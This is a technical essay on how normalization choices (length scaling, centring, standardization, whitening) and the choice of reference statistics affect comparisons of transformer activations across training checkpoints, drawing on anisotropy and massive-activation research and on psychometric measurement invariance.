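Transformers differ in how anisotropic they are and why, so one standard correction may not work for all of them. An older explanation is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in one direction, and all the representations drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubted that rare tokens fully explain anisotropy. All the character- and byte-level models they tested were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, even though such models have few rare tokens. The same was true of most vision transformers and of the speech models, whose average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional vision networks, which have no self-attention, were isotropic.

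Godey and colleagues also fed an untrained transformer block random embeddings plus a common vector. Whatever the length of that vector, the outputs had slightly higher cosine similarities to one another than the inputs did. A longer common vector made attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. Across training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line while attention sharpened. The researchers suggest that training favours sharp attention, and that anisotropy results from it.

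Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger models in EleutherAI's Pythia family have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training optimized their final LayerNorm for isotropy. This contradicts the strict claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. Godey and colleagues had already found exceptions, including the vision transformer MiT. But the Pythia result doesn't establish that the residual stream is isotropic, because a final LayerNorm can subtract an offset with its learned shift $\beta$ and shrink a large coordinate with its gain $\gamma$. The layers before it can still be strongly anisotropic.

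High cosines do not require self-attention either. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over the tokens instead gave 0.453. Ten sentences is a small sample, but an average so close to 1 is strong evidence that the final states point in nearly the same direction.

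Recent work has moved away from a single cause. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) returns to word frequency, following token embeddings across the checkpoints of Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT models. In the first two families, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions than rare ones did, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance from that position; the pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT. The paper argues that this confinement hides the curvature of the space and that training then amplifies a few nearly flat directions. As predicted, directions fitted to the activations during training captured an unusually large share of the gradient.

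In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small models with different settings. The geometry of the unembedding matrix depended strongly on batch size and weight decay, while the last layer's activations varied little. They advise comparing such measures only between models trained with matched settings. A base model and its post-trained version rarely have matched settings.

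It is largely settled that anisotropy is not inherent to the architecture, but nobody has fully explained what causes it. Researchers can't infer its size from the architecture, so they have to measure it in each model, layer and checkpoint.

### How massive activations grow during training

The massive activations that inflate the first token's norm are the most extreme of these coordinates, and they change little from one input to another. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them across the training checkpoints of nine Pythia models in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*. At each layer, they divided the largest absolute coordinate by the median one. Massive activations were absent at initialization. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the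 one with 12 billion.

The ratio developed differently at different depths. In the middle layers it climbed roughly with the logarithm of training time and was still rising when training stopped at step 143,000. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. One formula fits both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\, e^{-\lambda x_t} \log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

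Here $A$ is an amplitude, $\lambda$ a rate of decay, $K$ the final level, and $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift time. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the pure logarithmic climb. The formula explained on average 98.4% of the variation over time in 188 layers. A close fit is not very surprising with five free parameters for each smooth curve, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theory for why this form should hold. In practice, the difference between two checkpoints can have opposite signs in a middle layer and a late one.

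A ratio can also rise because its denominator falls. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, an October 2026 study by an overlapping team, reports such a case in a 51-million-parameter model. At layer 5, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400, although the massive activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank. The ratio kept rising after the peak because the median fell faster than the activation.

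The same study found that weight decay is one reason overall activation size stops growing and starts to fall. The team resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but fell by 11% with weight decay and a constant learning rate. Across runs with different settings, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved the peak. The team could run these experiments only on the 51-million-parameter model, and larger models may respond differently.

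In Pythia-410M, massive activations became more concentrated even after overall growth had stopped. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three coordinates' share of the first token's squared norm rose from 55% to 99%. If those three coordinates have the same values for every input and the others are unrelated, then by the offset formula the expected cosine between two inputs at that position would rise from 0.55 to 0.99, even though the other coordinates could carry the same information as before.

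The damage spreads when a researcher averages activations over all the tokens in a prompt. Take 100 tokens of norm 10, where the first has the same vector in every prompt and the others point in unrelated directions. The averages for two different prompts have an expected cosine of 0.01. If the first token's norm grows to 500 by a later checkpoint, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{500^2}{500^2 + 99 \cdot 10^2} \approx 0.96$$

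Excluding the first token solves the problem in this example, but in some models and training runs massive activations also occur at other positions.

A list of very large coordinates from one training run doesn't carry over to another. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had none of their top three coordinates in common. Within a run, the largest coordinates became stable early, by about step 4,000 in the most closely tracked version. A list made from a base model will therefore probably still apply to its post-trained versions, but the experiments did not cover post-training.

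### Participation ratio and the spread of chance cosines

Centring brings the average cosine of unrelated inputs back to zero, but individual pairs still scatter around it. The scatter depends on how many directions carry the variance. Researchers estimate that number with the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the variances along its principal directions. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $k$. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1, however many coordinates the model has.

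For two unrelated, centred activations, the dot product has variance $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, and the product of their lengths is typically about $\sum_i \lambda_i$. The standard deviation of their cosine is therefore roughly $1/\sqrt{PR}$, where $PR$ is the participation ratio. This is 0.016 when the variance is spread equally over 4,096 directions, so a cosine of 0.3 could not plausibly be chance, but it is 0.26 when the participation ratio is 15, so a cosine of 0.3 could easily be chance. The approximation breaks down when the participation ratio is close to 1.

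*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) allows for this scatter when testing whether one layer of a Llama model undoes the work of the previous one. The test uses the cosine between what adjacent layers write to the stream. For mismatched tokens, where no such relation could exist, the cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. That standard deviation is about twice what 4,096 equal directions would give and close to what about 940 would give. The researchers set their cutoff at −0.1, about three standard deviations below the mean.

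### When the comparison with chance fails

The same kind of check can fail when one coordinate has most of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes such a failure in his own research on how models represent morality and refusal. He built a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from difference-of-means directions and measured how much of another direction, such as one for refusal, lay inside it. His score was the length of the unit direction's projection onto the subspace, which ranges from 0 to 1. He then drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations and used the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold, or null.

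| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Null threshold | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio, raw | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| Participation ratio, standardized | 39 | 89 | 94 |

In Qwen, a direction had to lie almost entirely inside the moral subspace to score above chance. Random directions drawn from this covariance nearly all line up with the dominant coordinate, so they score high on any subspace that includes part of it. The chance threshold for the cosine between two directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Llama's threshold for the subspace was also lower, presumably because its moral subspace contains less of the dominant coordinate. The dominant coordinate also distorted comparisons between concept directions. In Qwen, two separately built directions, one for ethics and one for moral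 content, had a cosine of 0.90 before standardization.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the raw participation ratios to one coordinate carrying essentially all the variance, but this doesn't quite fit his figures. A coordinate with 59% of the variance limits the ratio to $1/0.59^2 \approx 2.9$, and one with 32% limits it to 9.8. His ratios of 1.0 and 1.5 would require other large coordinates to rise and fall with the largest, unless the figures come from different samples. Either way, OLMo doesn't have this problem, and the test gave the same result on its raw and standardized activations. A researcher who ran the raw test on all three models could have mistaken a difference in thresholds for a difference in how the models represent morality.

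Standardization did not settle every case. Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing each coordinate that had more than 5% of the variance, and in one comparison the two methods disagreed. Refusal scored 0.20 after standardization, above its controls at 0.10, but 0.21 after he removed the large coordinates, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. For such conflicts, he advises measuring at a different token position or with a different prompt format.

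A second failure, unrelated to large coordinates, occurred at the last formatting token before OLMo's reply, where the decision to refuse can be read. The positive control used moral directions held out when building the subspace. They should have scored high, but they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null threshold of 0.557. Since even known moral directions scored this low, a low score for refusal at this token could not show that refusal was separate from morality.

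The largest coordinate had only 0.2% of the variance there, and standardization barely lowered the threshold, to 0.52. The threshold was high because the participation ratio was only 14.7. A random direction in a space with $k$ equal dimensions has a typical projection of $\sqrt{3/k}$ onto a three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.45 for 14.7 dimensions and 0.03 for 4,096. The corresponding position was also narrow in the other models, with raw participation ratios of 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 9.4 in GPT-OSS-20B. In the first three models, ratios at the tokens of the request itself were 2.6 to 9.4 times higher. The test can still work at a narrow position. In GPT-OSS-20B the positive control scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48, so a positive control is needed to show whether the test works at a given position. If post-training narrows a position, a score of 0.4 could be well above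 chance in the base model and below it afterwards.

All this evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure was established in only one or two of the models. Standardization may also remove real structure along with the artefacts. Reblitz-Richardson notes that he can report only the failures he caught. One of these was in an earlier paper from the programme, which reported that a fragility score for probes differed 7- to 15-fold between late and early layers and fell from 18.3 to 4.7 late in training. After he divided activations by their root mean square, the difference between layers shrank to about twofold. The fall during training became a slight rise, from 13.8 to 15.0, and he withdrew the claim. He found the error by rereading the results after publication, not through the checks he now recommends.

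## Which normalization removes which difference, and what does it discard?

A metric can rise or fall depending on the normalization, because each one removes a different property of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson's withdrawn claim is an example. Most normalizations need constants estimated from data, such as a mean or a standard deviation. When comparing checkpoints, the most important decision is which checkpoint and texts to estimate them from.

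### Dividing by length

The simplest correction divides each activation by its own length:

$$u = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The projection of $u$ onto a concept direction is the cosine. This removes norm growth over layers and differences in scale between checkpoints or families, but also all variation in length between tokens. To keep that variation, a researcher can divide every activation by the layer's mean norm:

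$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose two tokens have norms of 40 and 60 and the same cosine of 0.1 with a direction, so their projections are 4 and 6. Dividing by their own lengths gives 0.1 for both, while dividing by a mean norm of 50 gives 0.08 and 0.12. (Sofroniew and colleagues use the layer's mean norm as their unit for steering.)

In the worked case, dividing by the mean norm changes the projection on charged prompts from 6 to 0.12 at checkpoint A and from 13 to 0.13 at checkpoint B. These values measure the component along the direction relative to the typical length of an activation, and they are almost the same at both checkpoints. The normalized projection on neutral prompts is 0.08 at A and 0.09 at B, so the gap between charged and neutral prompts is 0.04 at both.

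Dividing each activation by its own length also compresses large readings, because the concept's component is part of that length. If the rest of an activation has length 50 and lies at right angles to the concept's direction, a component of 10 gives a cosine of 0.20 and a component of 80 gives 0.85, so an eightfold increase in the component raises the cosine only about fourfold. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), whose method detects harmful prompts by their angles, presents this as an advantage, because angles leave out the intensity of a concept as well as norm growth with depth. It is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know whether training intensified an emotion.

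A cosine can also fall because something unrelated made the activation longer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block, which have large weights but little direct effect on the token scores. They lengthen the activation, so the final normalization shrinks its other components and makes the model's predictions less confident. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium and confirmed that they mainly change the model's confidence, not which tokens it favours. When such a neuron fires, the projection onto an unrelated concept direction stays the same but the cosine shrinks.

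### Does length carry information about concepts?

Dividing by length would be a mistake if length encoded the concept of interest. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in the seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models whose norm variation appeared earlier. They trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on activations scaled to unit length, and one on length alone. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment. The table gives accuracies averaged over the seven models.

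| Concept and dataset | Raw activation | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| Sentiment, short texts (SST-2) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| Sentiment, film reviews (IMDB) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Scaling activations to unit length changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length stayed near chance, even in Gemma-2-9B-it, where lengths vary most. For truthfulness, their accuracy was slightly above 50% in all seven models and at most 57.9%, so length may carry a little information about it.

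The interventions in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) indicate that a model's output depends more on an activation's direction than on its length. An earlier experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja, which held length fixed, indicated the same. This is expected in pre-norm models, because their blocks never receive the length. However, Aparin and Gaintseva found that length affects how fluently a model writes under strong steering.

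Dividing by length therefore loses very little for these three concepts. But the probes only sorted texts into two classes within one model. The experiments did not test whether length reflects a concept's intensity, or whether a change in length between checkpoints means anything. They also did not cover emotions or refusal, which feature in many claims about post-training. A linear probe on length alone can detect a concept only if it becomes steadily more or less likely as length increases, so it would miss one that appears at middling lengths.

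### Subtracting the mean and rescaling coordinates

Dividing by length leaves the shared offset in place. Centring removes it:

$$c = h - \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation over a reference corpus. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) combines centring with division by length. It takes the cosine between $h - \mu$ and a direction, with $\mu$ computed from 20,000 sentences, and averages it over the tokens of a sentence. The order of the two steps matters. If the researcher divides by length first, the offset has already contributed to that length.

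Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardizing each coordinate stops a few highly variable ones from dominating a dot product. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them to conceal what they knew. He built a direction from the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect options, then took the option with the largest projection as the one the model recognized. In Gemma-3, this method picked the correct option 38.9% of the time with raw activations and 73.5% with standardized ones (chance was 25%). The raw activations also contained the knowledge, but large coordinates obscured it.

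A trained probe is less sensitive to this. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardized each layer because coordinate variances differed greatly between layers, which could make some probes harder to train than others. They point out that standardization cannot change whether two classes are linearly separable, since a probe with a bias can absorb the shift and the rescaling.

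A difference of means cannot adapt in this way. If $v$ is the direction computed from raw activations, the direction computed from standardized ones has coordinates $v_i / \sigma_i$, and the projection (before scaling the direction to unit length) becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i\,(h_i - \mu_i)}{\sigma_i^2}$$

A coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 therefore gets one hundredth of its previous weight relative to a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. This rescaling helps if the coordinate's variation is irrelevant to the concept, but hurts if the model uses the coordinate to represent the concept. It also amplifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain only noise.

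Timkey and van Schijndel also tried replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector. This method needs no reference corpus. It improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization did. Ranking discards the sizes of the differences between coordinates, and the largest coordinates still tend to occupy the extreme ranks.

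### Removing principal components and whitening

The variation that dominates a comparison may lie along a direction that combines many coordinates. Principal component analysis finds such directions, $u_1, u_2, \ldots$, in order of the variance they carry. A researcher can delete the first $k$ of them from the centred activation:

$$h' = c - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (c \cdot u_j)\, u_j$$

The result depends on $k$, the number of components deleted. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted seven, following a rule of thumb of about one component per hundred coordinates. Agreement with human ratings stayed poor in the final layer of RoBERTa, but it improved when they deleted only one. In the final layer of GPT-2, no choice of $k$ gave a significant improvement.

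Sofroniew and colleagues applied this method to their emotion directions. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the top components that together explained half the variance, and removed these from each direction. For a projection, this has the same effect as removing the components from the centred activations. The removal reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their qualitative findings held without it. Neutral text was a sensible choice because the top components of emotional text might include the emotions themselves.

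Indirect evidence suggests that removing top components usually leaves concept directions intact. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) examined 17 models and found that concept directions built from activations lie mostly in directions where the unembedding matrix has low variance. The evidence is indirect because the activations may not vary most along the same directions as the unembedding matrix.

Whitening rescales every principal direction to the same variance instead of deleting a few:

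$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. The length of $w$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the mean, in standard deviations along each principal direction. The cosine between two concept directions becomes

$$\cos_w(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a)(b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b)}}$$

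If training stretches, shears or rotates the whole activation space by an invertible linear map, and the researcher recomputes both the directions and the activation covariance $\Sigma$, the cosine between the whitened directions stays the same. Whitening therefore removes many nuisance differences, but it also hides any real change of that form.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) shows that whitening can hide an overlap between subspaces that carries information. The study measured the angle between two planes in which a model tracked two timers. Whitening the within-class variation increased the angle to the range expected of unrelated subspaces. Before whitening, the planes shared a direction with 5.1 times the variance of a random one, and that direction alone accounted for about 47% of the above-chance accuracy in decoding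 one of the timers.

### Using the model's own normalization

All of these methods use a scale that isn't part of the model. In a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, a researcher can instead read the vector that the next block receives, $n = \text{RMSNorm}(h)$. Like division by length, this makes the reading independent of the norm of $h$. It also scales each coordinate by the model's learned gains $\gamma$, which no external statistic can supply. It doesn't remove the offset. Because the gains change the relative sizes of the coordinates, the concept direction has to be computed from normalized activations too.

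This suits questions about what a block can use. Theodoridis and colleagues also trained probes after the final normalization, where only a linear step remains before the token scores. Information that a linear probe cannot find there is of no use to the model's output.

However, each checkpoint has its own gains. If training doubles the gain on one coordinate, the measurement can change even though the residual stream is identical, because the model's computation has changed. Applying checkpoint A's gains to both checkpoints separates changes in the stream from changes in the gains, but it produces a vector that no block in checkpoint B receives. The method also fits OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 badly, because their blocks take the stream as input without normalizing it first.

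| Normalization | What it makes comparable | What it discards or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation's own length | Readings at different scales | Length differences between tokens; compresses strong readings |
| Layer's mean norm | Typical scale of layers or checkpoints | Any meaningful change in overall length |
| Subtracting the mean | Zero points | Real shifts shared by all inputs, if each checkpoint supplies its own mean |
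| Standardizing coordinates | Spread of individual coordinates | Real differences in spread; amplifies coordinates with little variation |
| Removing top components | Activations without their dominant variation | Any concept along those components; depends on how many are removed |
| Whitening | Spread in every direction, including correlations | Variance and overlap between concepts; unstable with few samples |
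| Model's own normalization | Inputs to the next block | Stream length; mixes changes in the gains with changes in the stream |

### Which checkpoint supplies the reference statistics?

The same formula can give opposite answers depending on where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from. The worked case shows this in one dimension if we standardize the projections themselves. Half of the prompts are charged and half are neutral, so the overall mean at checkpoint A is 5. The overall variance is the variance within each class plus the squared distance from each class mean to the overall mean, which is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. At checkpoint B, the mean is 11 and the variance is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$.

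If each checkpoint supplies its own statistics, the charged prompts score

$$\frac{6 - 5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{13 - 11}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.45$$

If checkpoint A supplies the statistics for both, checkpoint B's charged prompts score

$$\frac{13 - 5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.58$$

The first pair of figures shows where charged prompts fall in each checkpoint's own distribution. By that measure, training made them no more distinctive. The figure of 3.58 shows where checkpoint B's charged prompts fall in checkpoint A's distribution. They are far outside A's usual range, but so are many neutral prompts, whose average rises from −0.45 to 1.79. Doubling every activation would by itself have raised the charged prompts to 3.13, so most of the apparent change comes from the residual norm.

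Psychologists have the same problem when they measure people repeatedly. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* (Moeller, 2015) gives the example of pupils whose interest in school declines over the years. If a researcher standardizes the scores separately at each time point, every mean becomes zero and the decline disappears. This preserves the pupils' ranks at each time point but removes any change common to all of them. In the worked case, the same procedure erased the shift in checkpoint B.

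A real shift of this kind can be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models finetuned for a narrow purpose, such as spreading false facts about baking. The study ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions. Steering with this average difference produced text that resembled the finetuning data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

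Own-checkpoint centring deletes exactly this signal. Let $\delta = h_B - h_A$ be the difference for one input and $\bar{\delta}$ its average over the reference texts. Then

$$(h_B - \mu_B) - (h_A - \mu_A) = \delta - \bar{\delta}$$

The shift may be smaller in ordinary post-training. Mixing pretraining data into the finetuning data removed most of it, and according to the study, narrowly finetuned models may be poor stand-ins for models trained to chat. Even so, a change in the mean is not necessarily an artefact.

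Changing the reference statistics can also change a measurement when the weights stay the same. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) examined a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will develop, and recalibrated only the stored statistics in one of its normalization layers. The effective rank, another estimate of the number of dimensions in use, rose from 11.9 to 18.6 in one checkpoint and from 16.5 to 67.8 in another. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) controls for this effect by finetuning a robot-control model once with recomputed statistics and once with the base model's, to distinguish performance loss caused by the statistics from loss caused by the new weights.

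Pooling all checkpoints is a third option. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) standardizes its metrics over 120 measurements from several training runs. In the worked case, when both checkpoints are pooled, charged prompts score −0.43 at A and 1.08 at B. This preserves the shift between checkpoints, but adding a third checkpoint would change both scores.

Standardized scores, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero, so a rise from 0.45 to 3.58 does not mean that emotion increased eightfold. In *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs*, Moeller (2025) shows how misleading such ratios can be. Italy had reported 1.87 times as many Covid-19 deaths as the United Kingdom, but its standardized score was 24.5 times as high.

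Treating the unit and the zero point separately is often better. In the worked case, the researcher could divide each checkpoint's projections by that checkpoint's mean norm, then standardize both sets with checkpoint A's mean and standard deviation. Charged prompts would go from 0.45 at checkpoint A to 0.67 at checkpoint B, and neutral prompts from −0.45 to −0.22. This removes the doubling but keeps the shared shift of 0.22. The researcher can't tell from these figures whether checkpoint B represents more emotion in every prompt or only has a different offset.

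### Which texts, which tokens and how many?

The mix of texts in the reference corpus affects the scores, so two studies of the same models could publish quite different ones. If only 10% of the prompts in the worked case were charged, own-checkpoint standardization would give 0.86 at both checkpoints instead of 0.45, because the charged prompts would be rarer and stand out more. *LLM Microscope* (2025) takes its means and variances from an auxiliary dataset, which at least keeps them independent of the prompts under study. The reference texts should be identical for every checkpoint, and the activations should come from the same kind of token position as the readings.

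The first token needs separate treatment because of its massive activations. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens, but a value of 500 on the first token of each 100-token text. Including the first token raises the standard deviation to about 50, so standardization shrinks the variation among ordinary tokens about fiftyfold. If the massive activation grows to 1,000 at the next checkpoint, the standardized variation among ordinary tokens halves, even though those tokens' activations haven't changed.

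Excluding the first few tokens from the reference avoids this. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged from the 50th token of each story onward, but they did so because the emotion should be apparent by then. The narrow finetuning study, however, found its traces in the first five positions, so early tokens are worth analyzing separately, with reference statistics computed for each position.

The amount of data needed depends on the normalization. With 600 independent samples from a roughly normal distribution, the standard deviation of one coordinate is accurate to about 3%. Whitening in a model with $d$ = 4,096 requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances. Even if every direction had a variance of 1, estimates from 16,384 samples (four per coordinate) would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening would then amplify some directions and shrink others purely because of sampling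 error.

A covariance matrix estimated from fewer samples than coordinates has no inverse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates the matrix from 600 activations of the base model and adds 0.001 to every variance, a standard remedy called ridge regularization. This makes the matrix invertible but adds no information about the directions in which the samples don't vary. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, 600 samples leave at least 3,496 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The added constant alone determines the weight of those directions, so a different constant could give a different cosine.

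Dropping the poorly estimated directions also causes distortion. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) found that whitening with such a low-rank estimate systematically shortens the vector of interest, because part of the vector lies in directions that the sample missed. Keeping fewer directions can still work better overall. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened activations from Llama-2-7B to choose training data and got the best results by keeping 768 of the 4,096 dimensions.

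## What does psychometric invariance testing require, and can it be applied to activations?

In the worked case, the readings relative to the mean norm were 0.01 higher at checkpoint B for both charged and neutral prompts, so normalization could not settle whether the emotion or the baseline had moved.

Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they compare groups of people on a questionnaire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance* gives the example of a widely used mood questionnaire that counts shame and guilt as negative feelings. People in collectivistic cultures see these feelings somewhat positively, as forms of self-reflection, so two people in equally low spirits could answer differently because of their cultures. Such a questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, and psychologists have developed a series of tests to detect this problem.

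### Meredith's definition and the factor model

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used a definition that he credited to Mellenbergh:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here $x$ is a set of observed scores, $w$ is the latent value (the quantity the scores should reflect, such as mood), $v$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution of the scores. Invariance means that once we know a person's latent value, learning their group gives us no further information about their scores. Groups may still differ in mood, in which case their average scores will differ too. Invariance also holds only for the groups being compared. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women and stop being so once each sex is split by age.

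Nobody can observe latent values, so testing the definition requires a model of how scores depend on them. The usual choice is the factor model. For one indicator, such as a single question, it is

$$x = \tau + \lambda \eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the latent value, $\tau$ the intercept, $\lambda$ the loading and $\varepsilon$ an error that averages zero. A question with an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5 has an average score of 2 among people whose latent value is 0, and 3 among people whose latent value is 2.

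The average score in a group is then $\tau + \lambda\bar{\eta}$, where $\bar{\eta}$ is the group's average latent value. If groups A and B have the same loading, subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A = (\tau_B - \tau_A) + \lambda(\bar{\eta}_B - \bar{\eta}_A)$$

The observed difference is the intercept difference plus the loading times the latent difference. If the two groups are in the same mood on average but B's intercept is 0.3 higher, B's average score is also 0.3 higher. A larger sample only makes the estimate of this false difference more precise.

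### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists split the condition into levels, each adding a requirement to the one before. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain across countries, sets out the usual rules, which the first three rows of the table follow.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers may then compare |
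|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators measure which latent variable | The general structure only |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Latent variances, and how the latent variable relates to others |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Latent means |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Means and spreads of the observed scores themselves |

In the earlier thermometer example, metric invariance means that two instruments share the same unit, and scalar invariance means that they also share the same zero. With only a common unit, a researcher can still compare within-group differences across groups, because the intercept cancels. Under metric invariance, the gap between charged and neutral prompts is therefore comparable across checkpoints, but the level of either is not.

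Researchers disagree about which level of invariance a comparison requires. Most applied work stops at the scalar level, which Meredith called strong factorial invariance. He argued that fairness in hiring or admissions requires the strict level. If two groups of applicants are equally able but the test measures one with more error, different shares of each group will pass a cutoff, even when the intercepts are equal. Wu, Li and Zumbo also treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing countries.

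Activation probes can also have unequal error. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examined a direction shared across 17 languages and found that the probe's accuracy fell as languages became structurally more distant, with a correlation of −0.74. In four languages it was at chance. If the direction seems to transfer less well to some languages, the reason could therefore be that the probe is less accurate there. The same could happen between a base model and its post-trained version if a probe works better in one of them.

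Real instruments often fail at some level of invariance. Meredith's example used 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. He got a fully satisfactory fit only after letting the sexes differ on some tests by more or less than the shared factors predicted, and letting some error variances differ between the sexes. He attributed the difference on a general information test to education, because the men in the sample had more schooling.

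### Testing the levels in sequence

A researcher first fits a model with the same structure in each group and no other constraints. She then refits it with loadings held equal across groups, then intercepts as well, and perhaps error variances. Adding a constraint can't improve the fit, so she decides whether to accept each one by how much worse the fit gets.

The traditional measure is the rise in $\chi^2$, a statistic for the mismatch between the model and the data. It grows with the sample, and with thousands of people a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Cheung and Rensvold looked for alternatives in 2002 by simulating two-group comparisons with 20 measures of fit. One of the three they recommended was the change in the comparative fit index:

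$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

Here $df$ is the model's degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no indicator correlates with any other. By their rule, a drop of more than .01 counts against invariance. Chen added two limits in 2007. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, may rise by at most .015. The SRMR, which averages the errors in the predicted correlations, may rise by at most .030 in the test of equal loadings and .010 in the test of equal intercepts.

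*Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) applies these limits to a questionnaire on identity and self-efficacy, answered by 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls.

| Model | $\chi^2$ | df | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 262.4 | 16 | .993 | .057 | .012 |
| Metric | 275.9 | 20 | .992 | .052 | .013 |
| Scalar | 422.0 | 24 | .988 | .059 | .018 |

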